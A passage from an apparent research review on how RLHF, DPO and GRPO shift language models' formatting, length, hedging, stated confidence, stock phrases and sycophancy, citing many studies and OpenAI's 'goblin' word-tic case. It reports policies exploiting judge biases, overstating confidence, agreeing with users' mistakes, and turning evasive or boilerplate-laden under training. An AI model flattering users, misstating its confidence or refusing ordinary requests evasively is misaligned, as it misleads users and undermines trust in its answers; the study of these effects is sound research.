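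The length-controlled win rate also rose throughout the iterative run, from 20.7% after the first round to 28.3% and then 33.1%. This measure corrects for length but not for bold text or lists. Tests with known answers gave mixed results. Accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO, while results on harder mathematics and on coding barely changed.

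The PPO figures describe only the finished policy. They don't show whether lists also rose before bold text during that run.

### Models that already use a lot of formatting

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat-tuned version of Llama 3, used bold text in 54% of its AlpacaEval answers and lists in 68%. When Zhang and colleagues trained it further with offline DPO against four reward models, both patterns increased every time, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. Removing formatted answers from a judge's training data is therefore not enough to stop the growth.

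Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts to test versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it that other groups had trained further with preference optimization. The WPO method weights preference pairs. Training data and judges differ between these models, so the table shows how each model changed from the start of this training to the end, but not the effect of any single method.

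| Model | Bold | Lists | Exclamation marks | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.6% | 67.5% | 48.1% | 0.4% |
| after SimPO | 64.3% | 75.5% | 25.1% | 0.6% |
| after WPO | 71.7% | 76.9% | 23.7% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 86.9% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| after DPO | 94.3% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 5.3% |
| after SimPO | 90.9% | 76.3% | 31.4% | 4.1% |
| after WPO | 96.4% | 82.0% | 43.9% | 8.9% |

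When a feature is already common, further growth looks small in percentage points. WPO raised Gemma's share of answers with bold text by only 9.5 points, but it cut the share without bold text from 13.1% to 3.6%. Gemma's increase in log-odds was about 1.4, larger than Llama's 0.8, even though Llama's share rose by 18 points.

ArmoRM was the judge for the SimPO version of Gemma, so this model provides a rough test of whether paired comparisons predict how training changes a policy. In those comparisons, ArmoRM strongly favored bold text, was neutral on lists, and disfavored exclamation marks and links. After training, bold text increased, lists decreased slightly, and exclamation marks and links became much less common. Emoji also decreased, although ArmoRM had slightly favored them.

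### Counting elements instead of answers

Once every answer contains a list, only counts per answer can show further growth.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps against a reward model fitted to 3,000 comparisons. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. In a follow-up, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the formatting that these policies had learned to produce. The average answer contained about 16.5 headings and bold phrases and 15.5 list markers (the bullets and numbers that begin list items).

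The follow-up continued training six of these policies for 200 steps against edited copies of the reward model. The edits raised or lowered the reward for headings and bold text, and likewise for list markers. A control copy kept the original rewards. When the reward for headings and bold text went up, their number rose and leveled off within about 50 steps. When it went down, their number was still falling at step 200. Lists reacted more slowly, with a change in their reward having about five times as large an effect in steps 160–200 as in steps 20–30.

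In a longer test of 400 steps, Wang and colleagues increased the reward for all of this formatting and varied the KL coefficient. They described the extra elements per answer, compared with the control, as

$$\Delta s(t)=A\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where *A* is the number of extra elements at the plateau and τ is the number of steps needed to get about 63% of the way there.

| KL coefficient | Extra elements at plateau (*A*) | Steps (τ) |
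|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 |

The simple model gives the same kind of curve for average length. It predicts that reducing the KL coefficient to a quarter of its value quadruples both *A* and τ without changing the initial rate of growth. The initial rate was about the same at all three coefficients, roughly 0.12 to 0.15 elements per step, but *A* increased only by a factor of 1.9 and τ by a factor of 2.5.

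Wang and colleagues suggest that something else in training, such as clipping or the finite size of the updates, also pulls the policy toward the reference model. A pull equivalent to a KL coefficient of about 0.0065 would fit the three curves. In a later test, the estimated coefficient was 0.003 when the reward for formatting increased and zero when it decreased, so the explanation remains tentative.

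### Why formatting levels off while length keeps growing

The judge may also give less reward for each additional piece of formatting. Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting two kinds of formatting from 18,537 answers that contained both. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate losses.

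List markers add 0.311 to the score of an answer without formatting, but only 0.028 to the score of one that already has headings and bold text. Lists therefore raise the policy's score less once it uses headings. The size of this effect is uncertain because the joint deletion also merged the list items into one paragraph, so some of the drop in score may come from removing the line breaks.

Answers can keep getting longer even as formatting declines. When the edited reward model gave less reward for headings, bold text, lists and closing summaries, headings and bold text fell by 1.45 standard deviations relative to the control, while length rose by 1.28. With a much weaker KL penalty and a lower reward for formatting, the policy at first added a little formatting. After about 150 steps, it quickly removed the formatting, and its answers grew until all of them reached the token limit.

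Editing a reward model's preference for formatting can thus change length as well. Wang and colleagues forecast these side effects from the policy's answers before the edit, using

$$\Delta s_k\approx\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k,\Delta r)\big]$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is the amount of a feature in an answer, Δ*r* is the difference between the new and old reward models' scores, and κ is a fitted constant. The covariance is across answers to the same prompt. If the edit raises the scores of longer answers more, the formula predicts that length will rise, even if nobody intended to reward it. The formula applies the simple model's rule for correlated features to a change in the judge.

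The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they agreed across the six starting policies. They accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headings and bold text, lists, and length. A forecast based only on how much each kind of formatting raised the reward model's score accounted for 50% overall and 7% for length. In a repeat with GRPO, a forecast that allowed for GRPO's normalization gave the right direction for all 22 such changes and accounted for 75% of their size. These tests exclude two of the eight edits, under which a large share of answers reached the token limit.

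The same runs provide the clearest evidence that lists displace headings. More reward for headings and bold text at first increased the number of list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, presumably because these features often appear together. More reward for lists reduced headings and bold text by 0.12 standard deviations, which fits the finding that the reward model partly treats them as substitutes. Both effects had faded by step 200.

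### When formatting stops improving the answer

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* also tracked whether formatting was associated with quality. Its gold score was the average of scores from two stronger reward models. At several points in the 600-step run, Wang and colleagues removed all formatting from the policy's answers and rescored them to see how much of the growing gap between the proxy and gold scores came from formatting.

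At step 100, formatting's share of the gap was −20%. Deleting it lowered the gold score more than the proxy score, so the judge was, if anything, undervaluing it. By step 600, the share was +35%, and average length had grown from 224 tokens to 420. The early figure is less certain because the gap was still small, but the change in sign suggests that formatting improved the answers at first and that the judge later overvalued it.

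The results also depended on the judge. When the same starting policy was trained against a reward model built on Llama, its answers grew even longer, to 847 tokens, but formatting accounted for at most 4% of the gap.

More formatting isn't always a sign of declining quality. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues switched some of the trained policies to reward models fitted to 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. Formatting and length increased under all three new judges, but the gold score also rose and the gap narrowed. Since the gold score came from reward models rather than people, it may still overrate structured answers.

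### Where formatting grows in public models

Wang and colleagues tested whether larger models follow the same pattern by measuring formatting in Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. The share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, between supervised fine-tuning and the end of DPO. It then stayed flat through the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers and used no reward model. Each stage has only one checkpoint, so these figures can't show whether the rise during DPO was sudden or gradual.

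Formatting can also grow without a judge if the reward depends on it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, to follow a GRPO run on GSM8K. A feature that responds to paragraph breaks correlated at 0.93 with the training reward, and two that respond to line breaks and markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold text) correlated at 0.88.

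Much of what the policy learned was how to present its answer. On MATH-500, a harder test, accuracy rose by 13 points under strict grading, which checked the format, but by only 3 points under lenient grading. Growth in formatting is therefore weak evidence that a judge prefers it when the reward requires a certain format. The study also measured activity inside the model, which may not match the number of lists or headings in its answers.

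### Emoji

Hardly anyone has measured how emoji use grows during a training run. In before-and-after comparisons for Gemma, the share of answers containing emoji rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in one version and fell below 6.0% in two others. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share rose from 0.4% to 0.6%, a difference of about two answers out of 800, which is too small to show a trend.

Such low starting shares would also delay any growth. If 0.4% of a policy's answers contain emoji and it writes five answers per prompt, only about 2% of prompts will have an answer with emoji for the judge to reward. At Gemma's starting share of 6%, about 27% will. These estimates assume that emoji are equally likely on every prompt, but they probably cluster on prompts such as requests for social media posts, where they could become common much sooner.

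The best-known example from a leaderboard is the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena in April 2025. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and it differed from the model Meta released to the public. Users noticed its long, chatty answers with many emoji. But comparing the two finished models can't show when the emoji appeared in training, or whether a reward model, human preference data or supervised examples caused them.

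Chatbot Arena also offers a style-controlled ranking, which adds answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the regression behind the scores. Dubois and colleagues had made a similar correction on AlpacaEval, but only for length. The Arena version introduced in 2024 did not control for emoji, so any advantage from them would remain in the ranking.

Finished models can differ just as much in other small habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in text by GPT-4.1, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, and none for Meta's Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5 per 1,000 words before Meta's later training and none afterward, so later training can remove a habit as well as amplify one. The paper attributes the drop to RLHF, but with measurements only from before and after the later training, supervised fine-tuning could equally have caused it.

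## Hedging, caveats and expressed confidence

A short script can count lists and bold phrases. Uncertainty is harder to measure, because a model can express it in several ways, and training can change one of them without changing the others. It helps to keep four features apart:

- Hedging words, such as "perhaps" or "I think". Linguists call these weakeners, and call their opposites, such as "I'm certain", strengtheners.
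- Boilerplate caveats, such as "consult a doctor", which look much the same whatever the question.
- Stated confidence, a number that the model gives when asked, such as 8 out of 10.
- Token probabilities, which show how strongly the model leans toward one answer over the alternatives. Users normally never see them.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model's overconfidence varied widely with the answer format. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a rating. With ratings, it mostly did this by choosing 5, the top of the scale.

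### Judges that mark down doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) and strengtheners (expressions of certainty). Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. The annotators didn't favor strengtheners either, since plain texts beat texts with strengtheners slightly more often than not.

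Annotators may reject hedged answers partly because those answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had nine chat models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed uncertainty.

A reward model trained on the same four datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about the capitals of countries and had it score only the opening phrase of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means a plain opening should beat a weakener more than 99% of the time. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the reward model was scoring fragments without an answer, unlike the texts it had trained on. But the pattern matches the earlier results for length and lists,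 where a slight preference in the data became a strong one in the model.

Other judges have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every prompted language model it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed either certainty or uncertainty, and marked down uncertainty more. Fein and colleagues also found that an opening expression of doubt made reward models less likely to pick a correct answer.

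Policies trained on such preferences hedge less. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised model used more weakeners than strengtheners when Zhou and colleagues asked them to express their certainty, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. These comparisons cover only finished models, so they don't show when during training the change happened. The Llama comparison also doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

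The nine chat models almost never used either kind of marker without such a request (5% of answers according to the paper's text, 0% according to its table). Users seem to treat unmarked answers as confident. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with strengtheners.

### Stated confidence before and after PPO

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models also favor high confidence scores. They made two copies of answers from RewardBench, a public set of better and worse answers, and added a line with a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. Both the reward model ArmoRM and the implied reward of a DPO-trained model, Tulu 2, usually preferred the copy with the higher score, even for the worse answers, where a good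 judge should prefer the lower one.

Leng and colleagues tested how this affects a policy by training supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one run, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In another, 25% of the single-turn prompts did, and the ordinary reward model scored the whole reply, including the confidence score.

They measured the results with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

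$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. If 70% of a model's answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct, their bin has a gap of 20 points.

Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO made calibration worse. In their results for Llama 3 8B, however, calibration mostly improved, with a lower ECE after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons (six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning), probably because accuracy improved. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimate of average confidence. Otherwise the sum is an upper limit, but it should be close for models this overconfident.

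By this estimate, standard PPO raised Llama's stated confidence in all 12 comparisons, though only by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Where ECE fell, accuracy had risen more than confidence. PPO could therefore raise the model's stated confidence and still, in most cases, bring it closer to the model's accuracy.

Stated confidence rose much more in the run where the policy was asked for confidence scores, to an estimated average between 96% and 100% on every dataset. On school math problems answered without reasoning, the policy claimed 10 out of 10 almost every time but was right 10.5% of the time. The comparison suggests that ordinary training raises stated confidence slightly as a side effect, and that it rises much more when the judge scores the stated number.

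In the simple model, a feature this common at the start can grow without an initial delay. The supervised Llama model already averaged at least 86% by the same estimate. PPO went through the prompts only once, in 40 batches of 512, and Leng and colleagues report stated confidence only before and after training, so the rise could have come at any point in between.

Mistral's confidence also rose, but less than Llama's. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the run with confidence requests raised the estimated average confidence for direct answers from 90% to 92% for Mistral and from 87% to 99% for Llama. Mistral had a KL coefficient five times as large and a learning rate one-fifth as high, which would explain a smaller change, but the two models also had different reward models.

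### Two corrections

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO. Each training pair supplies a better answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and a worse answer *y<sub>r</sub>*, each with a high score *h* and a low score *l*. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where *R* is the reward model's score. It teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one.

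PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence number, scores the remaining answer, and adjusts the result:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here *r̂* is the score without the number, *r̄* is a running average of past scores, *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is 2. An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if the stated confidence is 1 and loses a point if it is 0.

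The table gives results for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without step-by-step reasoning. The AUC measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 20.8% | 92.6% | 0.589 |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 17.3% | 93.7% | 0.582 |
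| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 22.2% | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1% | 89.1% | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 0.584 |

Both corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. General helpfulness hardly changed: on MT-Bench, PPO-M scored 8.05 and PPO-C scored 7.87, compared with 8.00 for standard PPO.

Measured by AUC, PPO-C's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as standard PPO's did. Most of the improvement in calibration came from stating lower confidence overall, which brings the average closer to the accuracy but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

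The form of the PPO-C reward may contribute to this. Because the reward is linear in the stated confidence *s*, the policy earns the most reward by stating full confidence in any answer it expects to score above average and none in the rest. A penalty on the squared difference between confidence and correctness would make it best to state the true probability that the answer is correct. PPO-C also compares answers with the average reward score, and an answer can score above average and still be wrong.

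A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on this point. On school math with step-by-step reasoning, it raised a DPO-trained Mistral model's AUC from 0.525 to 0.718 and cut its ECE from 41.8% to 18.9%.

### Token probabilities

Training can make token probabilities more extreme even if the judge's scores don't depend on expressed confidence. Suppose a reference model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and the judge scores A 0.1 points higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by e², so A's probability rises to about 95% even though the model has learned nothing new about whether A is correct.

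Checkable rewards also encourage overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the objective itself causes this, because a policy maximizes its expected accuracy by concentrating probability on the answers most likely to earn the reward.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) also compared Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF in *Just Ask for Calibration*, and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities. They then tested whether RLHF models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence as a number. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed. In some prompts, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess to which the model gave the highest probability. The table shows the calibration error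 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Model | Sampled answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With one guess, stated confidence was better calibrated for three of the five models on SciQ and for all five on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses helped every model on SciQ, perhaps because it made the models consider alternatives, as it does for people.

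These results are compatible with those of Leng and colleagues, who compared stated confidence before and after training. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in the same finished models. Training can raise stated confidence and still leave it better calibrated than the token probabilities if it distorts the probabilities even more.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked token-level confidence through the training stages of Tulu 3 8B. Wrong answers that the model gave high probability made up 0.28% of answers for the base model, 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.79% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied their share by about four and DPO by 2.4, so much of the relative growth came before any preference training, although the paper calls preference tuning a massive accelerator. Here too there is only one checkpoint per stage.

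### Stock phrases and evasive answers

Judges can also make a policy more cautious. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model to choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. It trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used that model's scores as the reward for training the policy.

When users made harmful requests, policies trained for too long became harsh toward them or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies. This phrase reassures the user rather than qualifying the answer, so it shows that training with a judge can make boilerplate more common, but not that it can do the same for warnings or hedges. The paper gives examples but no counts, and doesn't say at which training step the phrases appeared.

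Several changes seemed to help. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and labeled the data using 16 principles instead of one. They also softened the labels, because the grading model gave its preferred answer a probability close to 100% when it reasoned step by step, and policies trained on such labels learned more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best.

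In the simple model, softer labels should help because they give a much smaller bonus to a stock phrase that regularly appears in the preferred answer. Under Bradley–Terry, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6 points, and a label of 60% to a gap of about 0.4. With a smaller bonus, the phrase should spread more slowly and settle at a lower level under a KL penalty.

Anthropic's earlier policies, trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, had a different stock reply, along the lines of "I can't answer that". The researchers attribute this to the instructions given to annotators. Annotators had picked the more harmless answer, and few answers are more harmless than a refusal.

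For the new paper, the researchers told annotators to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the older kind of policy scored worse on harmlessness later in its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive. Over the same training, a separate model that scored only harmfulness rated the policy's answers as less and less harmful. The scores come from several checkpoints, but nobody counted the evasive replies at each one, so the explanation remains a guess.

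The direction of the drift thus depends on what the judge rewards. The Anthropic researchers expected that their method could produce a model that heavily caveats certain kinds of advice. A rubric that rewards disclaimers, as in some of the medical runs discussed later, could do the same. Since judges mark down hedging words, a policy could learn to end every medical answer with "consult a doctor" while dropping "perhaps" from the diagnosis. A single count of cautious language would then change little, even though the answer had become more assertive.

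### Measurements during training

The most useful missing measurement is a count of hedging words at successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run whose judge penalizes them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces high stated confidence to a small set of components inside instruction-tuned models and suggests comparing pretrained, supervised and RLHF checkpoints as a natural next step.

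The best data series on stated confidence comes from *LoVeC* (2025), which rewarded good calibration. It used GRPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to state its confidence in long answers, starting from a supervised checkpoint.

| Training step | Average reward | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,500 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| 3,000 | 26.6 | 5.9 |
| 4,500 | 28.1 | 4.2 |
| 5,667 | 29.8 | 2.5 |

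The error fell by 29% to 40% between successive checkpoints, so the absolute improvement was largest at the start. This pattern resembles the simple model's curve for average length. But most checkpoints were 1,500 steps apart, so a short delay or a sudden early drop might not appear in the table.

In other runs with a similar goal, stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training that penalized overconfidence. At the start, the model rarely stated low confidence, so the reward had few low values to reinforce. Throughout training, the model varied its stated confidence little when answering the same question. Across test tasks of differing difficulty, its average confidence varied far less than its accuracy.

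The simple model predicts this slow start for rare features. If a policy states low confidence in 1% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain such an answer. The supervised training before the LoVeC run may have avoided the problem by starting the policy with a wider range of confidence scores. PPO-C may have had the same advantage, since the supervised Llama model stated more varied confidence than the RLHF version. A model that starts out stating near-certainty in every answer would be harder to correct with reinforcement learning alone.

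Token-level confidence can also rise quickly. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) tracked Intuitor, a method that uses the policy's own certainty as the reward. Certainty rose steeply whether the method trained on 100 examples or on the full dataset, so the problems with accuracy in each run could not have been detected from certainty alone. On the full dataset, accuracy dropped sharply at first and then recovered, while on 100 examples it rose steadily but leveled off lower than in any other run in the comparison.

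Most counts of uncertainty words compare a model's answers before and after training. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared word frequencies in answers to competition mathematics problems before and after training with GRPO and with a self-distillation method. Words that express uncertainty or certainty changed in frequency much more than other words did. Some became more common and others rarer, so a total count could miss much of the change.

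### Uncertainty in recent models

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 53 papers on how language models express uncertainty. Most of the papers prompted a model to express its uncertainty as a number, although users mostly see it expressed in words. Words are harder to score, because people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The review cites a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

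Ulmer and colleagues also analyzed five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Some models tended to use strengtheners when their answers were correct and weakeners when they were wrong, while others did the reverse. The subject and the conversation strongly influenced how often a model hedged.

Stated confidence may be less informative than Tian and colleagues' results suggest. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy in models without special training for the task. A model can be well calibrated on average despite a low correlation. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and its stated confidence is always 80%, it has no calibration error, but readers can't use its stated confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

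In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether models use hedging words consistently by their own standards. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated the model's internal confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and checking how many contradicted it, then averaged this confidence over all sentences that used the same marker.

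Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included as a category and 0.27 without them. A hedge from this model therefore carries some information, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" carries little. Liu and Cohan tested only models trained with RLHF and left the comparison with supervised models to later work, so it isn't clear whether training against a judge blurred these distinctions or the models never learned them.

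## Flattery and word habits across training steps and model releases

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked that the check include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, the company didn't find these increases especially alarming.

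The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Most of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", a personality setting whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which makes the mentions about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks from its reinforcement learning runs, some containing the creature words and some not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word, since an answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to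 favor playfulness. But training would make the word more common whether the reward favored the word itself or the playfulness that accompanied it.

### How the habit outlived its reward

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that the mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it.

One possible reason, under the simple model, is that adding a fixed amount to a rare feature's log-odds multiplies its share by about the same factor wherever it starts. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.013% of the others. If training shifts a parameter that both settings share and adds 1.1 to the log-odds, the shares rise to about 2.9% and 0.039%. Both roughly triple, but the increase outside Nerdy is less than 0.03 percentage points, which would be easy to miss.

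The second route was reusing the model's own outputs. Developers often use answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the word more common, the word enters the fine-tuning data, and the next model produces it more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Fine-tuning on examples that contain a rare word can also remove much of the slow early phase of its growth.

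OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy answers are left out. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the published prompt, days before OpenAI explained it.

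OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused outputs and how much from the reward, which may still have been active when the model's training began. OpenAI describes no run that removed only one of them. The company also investigated its own models, and it reports relative changes without the underlying rates. It released no step-by-step data, so it is unknown when the habit began, and it may have started before GPT-5.1. The cause is known in advance in the experiments discussed later, where researchers planted a preference for a word or for self-praise.

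### Flattery during reinforcement learning

Flattery is harder to count than goblins. Researchers usually study it as part of sycophancy, which takes several forms. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed three of them through the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positively the model comments on a text when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
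- Answer sycophancy is how far the model's accuracy shifts when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's mistake, in this case a poem attributed to the wrong poet.

Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the run. In a second run, with a 52-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy rose in both runs. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. They add that if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it.

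Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model on 266 popular misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The model scored this answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time.

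When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell, although mimicry had risen under reinforcement learning. The starting models and prompts differed between the two experiments, so a judge's preferences alone don't determine whether a policy becomes more or less sycophantic.

A more recent experiment reports results for successive checkpoints. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The judge was a language model with a rubric built around one value, such as supportiveness or social harmony. Each of the 20 values had two runs, one with a rubric that emphasized the value and one with a rubric that favored its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a request that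 didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them rewarded it. The social harmony rubric, for example, favored avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

The first measure, inappropriate agreement, counts only answers that go along with a claim the model should have challenged. The second rates each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table shows how far the runs with emphasized values exceeded their counterparts on average.

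| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) | Gap in agreeability score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.17 |

The gap in inappropriate agreement grew by 0.30 points per hundred steps up to step 250, then by 0.24 and 0.26 over the next two intervals. The growth was nearly linear, with no jump or plateau by the end. This fits the simple model, in which only rare features take a long time to start growing, because the behavior was common, at about 38% of answers in the run with a neutral judge. By step 250, the gap was positive for all 20 values.

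The effect is small, though, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps between paired runs went in both directions. These gaps also don't measure any drift that both runs share.

### Which forms come before preference training

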